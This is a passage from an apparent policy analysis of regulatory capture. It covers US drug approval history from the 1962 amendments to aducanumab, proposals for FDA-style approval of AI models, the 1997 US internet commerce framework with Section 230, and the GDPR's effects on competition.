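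Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors found out, but drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets after both one year and four years. Using the American Medical Association's ratings of drugs and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, he estimated that the amendments prevented no more than $100 million to $150 million of waste a year. He also estimated that consumers lost about $50 million a year through weaker price competition. He concluded that the overall cost of the amendments to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs.

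The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that doctors learn from experience. Seidman points out that a doctor can't learn much about a drug without a large controlled experiment, so steady sales may mean only that nobody noticed the drug didn't work. The medical association's ratings also give the amendments some support. Of the drugs it rated, the association considered 8 of 80 from 1960–62 ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought the statistical evidence for a real change was too weak, and sales of the doubtful drugs were small in any case. He also excluded mixtures of existing drugs from his main estimate. The FDA later reviewed products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 to be ineffective.

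### The drug lag and the FDA's replies

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, by the pharmacologist William Wardell (1973), compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the US. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first. The American delay became known as the drug lag, and it was worst for heart, stomach and lung medicines, diuretics and antibacterial drugs.

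The FDA argued at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before the amendments. The number had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted, but Peltzman's model accounted for this fall and predicted a recovery that never came. The agency also argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that its criteria for importance were subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant drop.

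FDA officials also argued that other countries saw fewer new drugs too, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), tested this by using Britain as a control. Thalidomide had frightened British doctors and companies too, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except the US amendments, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. More careful calculations put the increase at a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total rise in costs. This estimate is more credible than Peltzman's, because he blamed the amendments for everything his model could not explain.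 It may be too low, since British companies also had to meet US rules to sell in America.

Wardell had more influence on the FDA than Peltzman did, because he discussed particular drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and FDA staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to block them. In 1974 Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, withdrew the claim that Americans had every valuable medicine. But practolol, a heart medicine that Peltzman had named at the 1973 hearings as missing from the US market, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975.

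When the FDA moved two strict heart-drug reviewers to other jobs, associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the agency had given in to industry. A government investigation reported in 1977 that senior officials had pushed aside, sometimes unlawfully, reviewers who treated companies as adversaries. It also found some improper contacts with drug companies, but concluded that these had not caused the officials' actions, because the officials already believed the agency was too hostile to new drugs. Although the companies got what they wanted, the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because industry influence was not shown to have caused the result.

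*The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, found Britain still ahead of the United States by an average of 1.9 years. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a literature review, reported that most studies also found long delays in Sweden and Norway.

### White House bodies against overregulation

President Ronald Reagan set up the Task Force on Regulatory Relief in January 1981, with Vice President George Bush as chairman, to find federal rules that cost too much. Its lawyer, C. Boyden Gray, told a business audience that year that companies could turn to the task force if an agency did not solve their problem. Critics took this as an invitation to go around the agencies. In 1982, for example, aspirin makers complained to the White House budget office, which worked closely with the task force, about the health department's plan for a label warning parents that aspirin could trigger Reye's syndrome,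 a rare and often fatal illness, in children with flu or chickenpox. The department then dropped the plan, and the warning became compulsory only in 1986.

In 1988 the task force asked the FDA to speed up approval of drugs for AIDS and other deadly diseases, and the agency issued new procedures that October. Companies wanted this, and so did AIDS activists, who surrounded the FDA's headquarters the same month to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In Yandle's terms, the activists, who had a strong case, were the Baptists.

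Bush also asked the President's Cancer Panel to study how drug regulation affected treatments for cancer and AIDS. The panel appointed a nine-member committee led by Louis Lasagna, a pharmacologist and long-standing critic of the drug lag. According to Pink Sheet's *Cancer/AIDS Drug Approval Process to Be Reviewed*, the members included the head of the drug company Upjohn, one scientist each from Merck and Burroughs Wellcome, and a lawyer from a Washington firm. Burroughs Wellcome made AZT, then the only approved AIDS drug. The other members came from universities and cancer centers. According to The Cancer Letter, the committee's 1990 report called for faster approval and wider access to experimental drugs for life-threatening diseases. The National Cancer Institute had accused the FDA of demanding too much proof, and the committee also gave the two agencies a place to settle their differences.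 Committee members said in The Cancer Letter's *Improved NCI Relations With FDA Cited As Model For Government Accord* that relations improved dramatically within a year.

The Council on Competitiveness, under Vice President Dan Quayle, took over this work after Bush became president. In November 1991 it announced changes that officials expected to save more than a million lives by 2000 and cut companies' research costs by at least $1 billion a year, according to Los Angeles Times' *FDA Likely to Speed Approval of New Drugs* (1991). The main proposals were to:

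- pay outside contractors to review some applications;
- let review boards at hospitals and universities, instead of the FDA, clear early trials;
- give "accelerated approval" to drugs on the basis of early signs of benefit.

The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, told BioWorld that all the reforms were good ideas. BioWorld also reported that Representative Ted Weiss, who led a House inquiry, said the White House was pressing the FDA to go further despite the agency's "serious misgivings". The committee's report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Rips Plan to Alter Drug Approval System* (1992), noted that the proposals closely matched a "wish list" that drug companies had given Vice President Quayle's Competitiveness Council at a secret meeting. In a letter to President Bush quoted in the Pink Sheet's *Quayle Competitiveness Council Has "Reformed the Drug Approval Process*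 (1992), three health charities said the council had a veto over federal rules and was a "back door way to circumvent" the law on how agencies make them. The council was not bound by that law, so it could hear one side in private.

The resemblance to the wish list shows that the industry tried to influence the council, but patients had asked for some of the same changes. The best evidence against the council is that it went beyond what those patients needed by seeking accelerated approval for any condition that lacked a satisfactory treatment, however mild. The House committee wanted to limit accelerated approval to serious or life-threatening illness, and the FDA's final rule of December 1992 did so. Because of publicity and the FDA's own legal powers, the rule kept the most useful part of the reform and dropped the most doubtful. President Bill Clinton abolished the council the next month.

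### User fees and deadlines

Part of the delay occurred because the FDA had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data and about $442,000 a year for each approved product. A small company can usually get the fee for its first application waived. The application fee does not depend on whether the FDA approves the drug. In return for the fees, the agency aims to finish 90% of ordinary reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods begin after a 60-day initial check.

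Fees now cover roughly three quarters of the cost of reviewing drugs. The law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of fees and targets with the industry before Congress votes. This gives companies some influence, because the agency would have to lay off reviewers if Congress let the law lapse. Lurie and Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen reported in *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals* that FDA medical officers had complained of lower standards. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2000) counted seven drugs that had come off the market in three years after faster approval. But the GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

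In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster drug approval was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together. They converted this into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. To estimate the harm, they attributed to faster review all deaths from drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even with this extreme assumption, the loss was about 56,000 life-years. The estimated gain is at least two and a half times as large, but it is a dollar value converted into years, not a measurement of how much longer patients lived, and it includes company profit.

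*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before a review deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and others again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

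These results are compatible with Philipson's, because hiring more reviewers can speed up decisions without making them worse, while a fixed deadline can lead a reviewer to approve a drug before resolving remaining doubts. Congress could have paid for the extra staff from taxes and let reviewers extend the deadline in difficult cases.

### How large companies can gain without capture

Large companies often get drugs approved faster than small ones. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) explains how this could happen without the favoritism a follower of Stigler might suspect. In Carpenter's model, an honest regulator learns about a drug gradually and cannot easily take back an approval, so it waits until it is confident enough. It also responds to pressure from patients, so it approves the first drug for a disease quickly and takes longer with later ones, because patients already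 have a treatment. Large, experienced companies can also get faster approvals because the regulator knows more about them.

Suppose the regulator wants odds of at least 19 to 1 that a drug is good (95% confidence), and each successful study doubles the odds. A company with a long record of reliable trials may start at 4 to 1 and need three studies, while an unknown company that starts at even odds needs five. The newcomer faces a barrier to entry even though nobody lobbied and the regulator used the same standard for both.

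The cost of trials has a similar effect. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies after regulation tightened. Peltzman, who had theoretical reasons to look for capture, thought the 1962 amendments were hard to explain as a disguised cartel because, in his account, they harmed consumers without making drug companies richer.

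### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two identical trials of aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, patients on the higher dose in one trial appeared to have declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. FDA officials then spent months working with Biogen to interpret the results, and the agency and the company prepared a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers.

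In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 advisers whether the positive trial of Biogen's drug aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. An FDA statistician had also rejected the evidence. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through the accelerated route it had created in 1992. It reasoned that aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. Its officials had told the advisers that they were not relying on the drug's effect on amyloid. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

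Staff of two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in one year, and that the agency had not properly recorded all of them. This case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's standard than the purge of the 1970s does. The law sets a benchmark for the public interest, the advisers thought the evidence fell short of it, and Biogen worked hard for approval. It is less clear that Biogen's work caused the decision. Patient groups also campaigned for the drug, and the officials may simply have believed in it. Months of working with Biogen could have strengthened that belief, which would make this cultural or information capture, but nobody has shown that the officials would have decided differently without that contact. The amyloid theory was also plausible. In 2022 a similar antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline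 by 27% in a large trial.

Other institutions limited the damage. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. Congress also let the FDA require companies to have a follow-up trial under way before it grants accelerated approval.

### An "FDA for AI"

People have proposed an AI agency modeled on the FDA since 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The idea became better known after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for AI licenses in 2023. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), an August 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, argued that the US should check its most powerful AI models before they reach the public, as it does with medicines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, backed FDA-style approval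 in October, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026).

The most useful rule to copy is that a company must produce evidence before it can sell. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, stresses that drug companies run trials under rules that the FDA sets, whereas AI companies largely decide for themselves how to test their models. AI models could also go through trials in stages, in which a developer tests a model internally, releases it to a small group of monitored users, and opens it to everyone only if each stage goes well. This would take far more money than the government now spends. Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, at $15 million, about what the FDA collects for three new drug applications.

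Carpenter (2024) doubts that the rest of the analogy works, at least in a simple form. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a fixed chemical that a company wants to sell for a stated disease, whereas developers update AI models every few months, customers adapt them, and people use them for purposes that nobody listed. The FDA has never fully solved this problem either, since doctors also prescribe approved drugs for other diseases, but the drug itself stays the same. Another difficulty is that nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms from AI. A trial with 3,000 patients can show how often a drug damages the liver, but a similar trial of a model can't show how often it will help someone attack people who never used it.

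AI also has no agreed endpoint, the result that a trial must show for a product to pass. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would decide that a model is safe enough. Events in 2026 suggest that without an answer, the requirements are unclear. In June the White House set up what it called a voluntary review of new models, then cut off public access to one of Anthropic's models over security fears. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser, called the result licensing in practice and complained that nobody knew the requirements. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same complaint, although it also considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed.

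Some critics would object even to clear requirements. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that approval would hold back AI as it has held back medicines. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* added that AI models produce speech, so banning them before release might violate the US Constitution. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that an approval agency would probably punish companies that politicians dislike. The drug lag gives the first objection some support, but Peltzman's and Wardell's methods also show how much critics would need to prove to establish it.

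A ten-month review would be very slow for AI, since a model may be out of date by then. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a body funded by AI companies review models for up to 30 days. That limit is much shorter than the FDA's. The study of drug deadlines suggests letting reviewers pause the deadline, as a precaution, when a test turns up something they don't understand.

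## Internet rules: the US framework of 1997 and the EU privacy law of 2018

In the 1990s the US government chose to leave most of the commercial internet to companies and their customers. The European Union (EU) took a different approach to privacy with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers almost every organization that handles personal data in Europe. In arguments about AI, people often cite the American choice as proof that restraint works and the European one as proof that regulation backfires. Some evidence supports each claim, but less than its supporters suppose.

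### The 1993 task force and Section 230

President Bill Clinton's administration set up the Information Infrastructure Task Force in 1993 to coordinate federal policy on computer and telephone networks. Commerce Secretary Ron Brown chaired the task force, whose members were senior federal officials. Its committees worked on telecommunications, information policy and practical applications. According to *The Information Infrastructure Task Force*, a government description of the group, the officials assumed that private companies would "build and run virtually all" of the network.

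Outsiders advised the task force through a separate council, which Clinton created under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to the White House's *United States Advisory Council on the National Information Infrastructure* (1993). The Los Angeles Times' *Information Highway Panel Is Formed* lists executives from MCI and Microsoft, a former chairman of Apple, a schoolteacher, a city official and a disability advocate among the council's 28 members. The council gave companies a formal way to be heard under a law that requires balance and openness, whereas AT&T and others had made their case to Nixon's staff in private in 1969.

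In 1995 a New York court alarmed online services by holding that Prodigy, an early online service, was legally the publisher of a message in which a user accused a brokerage of fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the court relied on Prodigy's efforts to moderate its message boards with screening software and "Board Leaders" who removed messages. Another court had earlier ruled in favor of CompuServe, which did not review what users posted. A service could therefore protect itself by not moderating, a perverse incentive that the Cato Institute calls the "moderator's dilemma".

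Congress removed the dilemma with Section 230, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The section, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects the service from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking claims.

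The same 1996 law made it a crime to send indecent material to children online, the part most of Congress cared about. In the Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts*, the legal scholar Olivier Sylvain said Section 230's sponsors were "very clever" to link a deregulatory plan with child protection. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban in June 1997 but left Section 230 in place. In Yandle's terms, the bootleggers kept Section 230 after the Baptists lost their ban, although Section 230 also had a respectable purpose of its own.

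### The framework of July 1997

Clinton's adviser Ira Magaziner led the interagency group that wrote *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. He had earlier run Clinton's failed health care plan, whose closed meetings had led to a lawsuit under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He worked more openly on the framework. According to the White House's *About a Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the group spent 18 months consulting academics, businesses, consumer groups and internet users, and put a version online for comment in December 1996. In a November 1997 interview, *The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, Magaziner said the framework went through 18 drafts.

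The White House published the framework on July 1, 1997, with five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and industry should regulate itself wherever appropriate.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where government has to act, it should support a predictable, minimal, consistent and simple legal environment.
4. Governments should recognize what is unusual about the internet, and not assume that rules for telephones and broadcasting fit it.
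5. The same legal principles should apply across state and national borders.

Magaziner explained why his group had rejected the model used for telephones and broadcasting. Governments regulated broadcasters because radio spectrum was limited, and telephone companies because networks cost so much to build that governments licensed monopolies. On the internet he saw "almost unlimited bandwidth and massive competition", so neither reason applied. He also thought that nobody could predict where the technology was going, and that this made a wrong rule riskier than no rule.

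The group asked for some government action: new international treaties to protect copyright, a common legal code for online contracts and a worldwide ban on internet tariffs. It left privacy mostly to companies and supported private efforts to manage internet addresses. Magaziner nevertheless described the result as a commitment by government not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter.

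The framework was unusually influential for a document with no legal force of its own. Clinton told federal agencies to follow its principles in a memorandum printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). In 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to put tariffs on electronic transmissions for the time being, and Congress barred new taxes on internet access for three years.

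### The test of self-regulation on privacy

Magaziner expected companies to protect privacy because customers would not buy from sites they distrusted. He also doubted that officials could police tens of thousands of new websites a week. Industry groups would instead write codes of conduct, audit websites and award a seal to those that complied. The administration promised to "reevaluate this policy" if private efforts did not protect privacy effectively.

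The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, checked whether this worked. In 1998 it found that 92% of commercial sites in a random sample collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. Congress passed a law that year to protect children's data. For adults' data, most commissioners wanted to give industry more time. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) then reported a new survey that judged sites by four practices: notice of what they collect, choice about how they use it, access for people to see or correct their data, and security.

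| | Random sample (335 sites) | Busiest sites (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four practices, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

The commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a law that would require all four practices. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, calling the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of course unwarranted (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*). Commissioner Thomas B. Leary supported some legislation but thought clear notice alone would usually be enough (*Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*).

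These figures give Magaziner's argument some support, since the busiest sites, which had the most reputation to lose, met the full standard about twice as often. But customers can't see what a company does with their data after a sale, so a careless company loses few of them. The survey may also have made the industry look better than it was, because the FTC mostly counted what sites promised and could not check what they did. Congress did not pass the law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and focused on enforcing existing laws.

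### Whether restraint built the US internet industry

The legal scholar Anupam Chander made the case for restraint in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), arguing that US companies pulled ahead because Congress and the courts shielded them from liability for what users did and imposed few privacy rules, while companies in Europe and Asia faced more legal risk. Section 230 probably helped small companies in particular, because a site that hosts millions of posts can't check them all and even a weak lawsuit costs money to fight. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) notes scholars' view that the law gets cases dismissed faster and more predictably than the constitutional right to free speech would. Faster, more predictable dismissals lower a barrier to entry for new companies.

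Chander's explanation is plausible for sites built on users' posts, such as YouTube and Facebook, but less so for the industry as a whole. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started in 1994 or 1995, before Section 230 and the framework. The US also had a large market with one main language, strong universities and plenty of venture capital, and the government had paid for much of the internet's early development. Telephone regulation helped too. The FCC's decisions on customers' equipment let people plug in modems, and the agency exempted online services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local networks. Without these rules, telephone companies could have made it expensive to go online.

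Magaziner's case depended on many rivals, but a few companies came to dominate search, social networks and online advertising. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. This shows that an industry with few rules can still become concentrated, although a 1997 privacy law might not have prevented the concentration and could have made it worse.

The restraint left some people who were harmed without any remedy. In April 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the recent Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the telephone number of Ken Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Furious strangers called him day and night. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared, and he sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. Nobody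 has ever identified who posted them, according to NPR's *The story of Section 230 goes back to an AOL troll* (2021), so Zeran had nobody else to sue.

The Congressional Research Service reports that courts following the Zeran ruling have dismissed claims of negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking. Congress could have chosen a middle course, like the one in a 1998 copyright law, which protects an online service only if it removes infringing material after the owner complains. A similar rule would have helped Zeran, although people can abuse it by complaining about lawful posts they dislike.

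### How a decision not to regulate can be capture

A government's decision to leave companies alone can be corrosive capture if the companies brought it about against the public interest. Critics of the 1997 framework can point to its drafters' close contact with industry. Its first principle calls for private companies to have a formal part in policy making, and RFE/RL reported that Clinton presented it to an audience of mostly computer executives. As Stigler and Olson would have predicted, copyright owners, who were few and well organized, got government protection, while people who wanted privacy got voluntary codes.

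But the framework itself does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Consumer groups took part, anyone could read the drafts, and Magaziner gave a public-interest reason for caution that many people with no financial stake shared. The administration also rejected an important demand from software companies when it kept its export controls on strong encryption.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger for the years after 2000. The administration had said that the public interest required effective privacy protection, and the FTC had found that self-regulation fell well short of it, yet policy stayed where most of the industry wanted it. Companies had formed the Online Privacy Alliance to promote self-regulation, but it is hard to show that their lobbying was decisive. Many Republicans opposed new regulation on principle, the dot-com crash made lawmakers more reluctant to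 burden the industry, and after the attacks of September 2001 Congress was more interested in surveillance than in privacy.

Inaction is hard to investigate because it leaves little evidence. An agency that writes a rule produces drafts that critics can compare with what companies asked for. But if Congress never votes on a bill, there may be no document that explains why.

### What the GDPR requires

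The EU already had a privacy directive from 1995, which each member state put into its own law. The GDPR replaced it with a single regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to enforce on May 25, 2018. It also applies to companies outside the EU that sell to people there or track their behavior. An organization must, among other things:

- have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh;
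- collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose;
- let people see, correct, delete and move their data;
- report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk;
- assess the risks before it uses data in ways likely to endanger people's rights.

Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Large technology companies lobbied hard against the law while the EU was drafting it. So even if the law later strengthened Google, it would be hard to call that regulatory capture.

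*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) describes two main ways the EU privacy law could favor large companies. A large company can spread compliance costs over more sales, and a business choosing which suppliers to trust with its customers' data may prefer a big, well-known one.

### What researchers found about competition

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the published paper by the same three economists, examined the second possibility. Websites use outside vendors to show advertisements, measure traffic and host content, and many of these vendors receive data about visitors. The economists recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU, but concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

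The researchers measured concentration with an index, the sum of the vendors' squared market shares. Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 website contracts. The index is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38. If websites then cancel 15 contracts, mostly with the smaller vendors, and leave 48, 25 and 12, the index rises about 12%, to 0.43. The largest vendor's share grows from 50% to about 56%, even though it lost two contracts.

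The increase came mainly from vendors that use personal data and from the growing relative share of Google and Facebook. But Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy & Market Concentration*, an earlier version, reported that overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their old levels by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising vendors. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European privacy law and global markets for data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found fewer connections and higher concentration. Websites aimed at people outside the EU cut back as well, so studies that use such sites for comparison may underestimate the GDPR's effect.

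In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the GDPR reduces both app use and consumers' gain from apps by about a third in the long run.

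The estimated loss is large because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. If 10 of every 1,000 new apps become hits, a rule that halves the number of launches eliminates about five of those hits. If developers could predict success, the rule would eliminate only failures, and users would lose little.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group, such as a set of apps the GDPR did not affect, and concluded that it probably overestimated exits. From August 2018, Google also required new apps to work with a recent version of Android, which could have discouraged launches. The fall in new apps is too large to dismiss, but the study can't fully separate the law's effect from that of other changes in the store.

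Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman did have a comparison group in their study of venture capital. They compared EU technology companies with American ones from July 2017 to September 2018, and calculated the effect like this:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

If EU investment grows by 5% and US investment grows by 20%, this method counts a 15-point loss for the EU. In their 2018 working paper, the economists found that the GDPR reduced the number of weekly EU deals by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. These figures depend on the assumption that the two markets would otherwise have moved together. They also cover only about four months of enforcement, when investors may have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be.

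Later studies found more mixed effects. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. Before the law, some privacy-conscious people repeatedly deleted their cookies, so each looked like many different visitors. Once they could opt out, the remaining data became cleaner and more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. Lefrère and colleagues (2022), in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, found no significant drop in the amount of new content that EU news and media websites published.

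### The missing value of privacy

None of these studies estimates the value of the GDPR's privacy protection, so they can't show on their own that the law is overregulation. Some of what they count as harm may be the benefit lawmakers wanted. When a website stops sending visitors' data to 15% of its vendors, those vendors lose business and the visitors gain privacy. Some of the apps that disappeared may have depended on data that users would not knowingly have given them. The NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, reports that European apps became less intrusive.

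Suppose that all the apps a person uses are worth $60 a year to them, and that the GDPR reduces this by a third, or $20. The law is then worthwhile for that person only if the extra privacy is worth more than $20 a year, which is hard to determine. People tell pollsters that they care a lot about privacy but often give it up for little in return. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, many students gave away their friends' email addresses in exchange for pizza, and the friends had no say. The students may not value privacy much, or they may be unable to judge what might happen to the data.

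### The GDPR in AI debates

Opponents of AI regulation use the GDPR as a warning. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said the law burdened smaller companies with endless compliance costs and the risk of huge fines. That September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report on Europe's economy for the EU, called for a radical simplification of the law and said it had raised the cost of data for EU companies by about 20% compared with US ones. His figure matches an estimate in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024), which compared how EU and US companies used cloud computing. The estimate doesn't measure the law's benefits to Europeans.

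The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, responded in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. The package is part of a program that aims to cut companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, and smaller companies' by at least 35%, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*. On June 29, 2026, the EU adopted the part on AI, which delays some duties under its AI Act. The changes to the GDPR have moved more slowly. Member states agreed on their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still need a deal with the European Parliament.

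*Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the member states' version. Companies would have to report a data breach only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so. They would need consent for fewer cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize visitors. But the member states removed a plan to let people set their cookie preferences once, in their browser, which could have spared users and small websites a lot of trouble.

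The most disputed change concerns companies that train or use AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that, according to the privacy group noyb, these companies would be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data, so they would not need consent. The data would include old social media posts and information about people who were never customers. Critics add that few European companies have enough data and capital to benefit as much as Google, Meta or OpenAI. If so, the change could strengthen incumbents, as critics of the GDPR say the original law did. It might still help small European developers that can't afford lawyers to work out what the present law allows.

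The Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 but did not carry out an impact assessment, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. The article describes how a trade union institute applied the proposed rules to four past cases to estimate some of the lost protection. In one, Uber drivers used the GDPR to get information about how the company's software made decisions about them, and a Dutch appeals court largely sided with them in 2023. The researchers concluded that drivers would find this harder under the proposed rules. Four cases are too few to tell how often this would happen, but the Commission published no better estimate.

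Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July 2026, industry was complaining that simplification was too slow, while digital-rights groups were complaining that it went too far. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for the GDPR, blamed member states for weakening the simplification (Agence Europe, *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification*). In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, called for rejecting the entire package.

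### Comparing the two choices

Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before the GDPR took effect, so the law can't be the reason that Europe has no equivalent, though people often cite the size of American internet companies when they compare the two policies. Europe's earlier privacy directive may have held companies back, but regulators enforced it weakly. US and EU liability rules also differed less than many people assume. Since 2000, EU law has protected websites that host users' posts from liability, as long as they act once they know that something is illegal.

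Both policies can favor companies that already have a lot of data. With few limits on data collection, the company with the most users learns the most and can sell the best-targeted advertisements. If companies need consent, people may give it more readily to a service they use every day than to a small vendor they don't know. A government that wants more competition therefore needs measures aimed at competition, such as antitrust cases or a right to move data to a rival, whichever privacy policy it chooses.

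Both policies have also been hard to correct. The Clinton administration promised to reconsider self-regulation if it failed, but only Congress could pass a general privacy law, and it did not act after the FTC reported that self-regulation had fallen short. In the EU, Parliament had not agreed on a position almost a year after the Commission proposed loosening the law, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments. Congress could have made the American promise more credible by passing a privacy law in 1997 that would take effect in 2000 unless the FTC found that self-regulation was working. Companies would have had to show results to avoid regulation, and opponents could not have blocked the law by delaying a vote.

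## US advisory bodies on AI, 2018 to 2024

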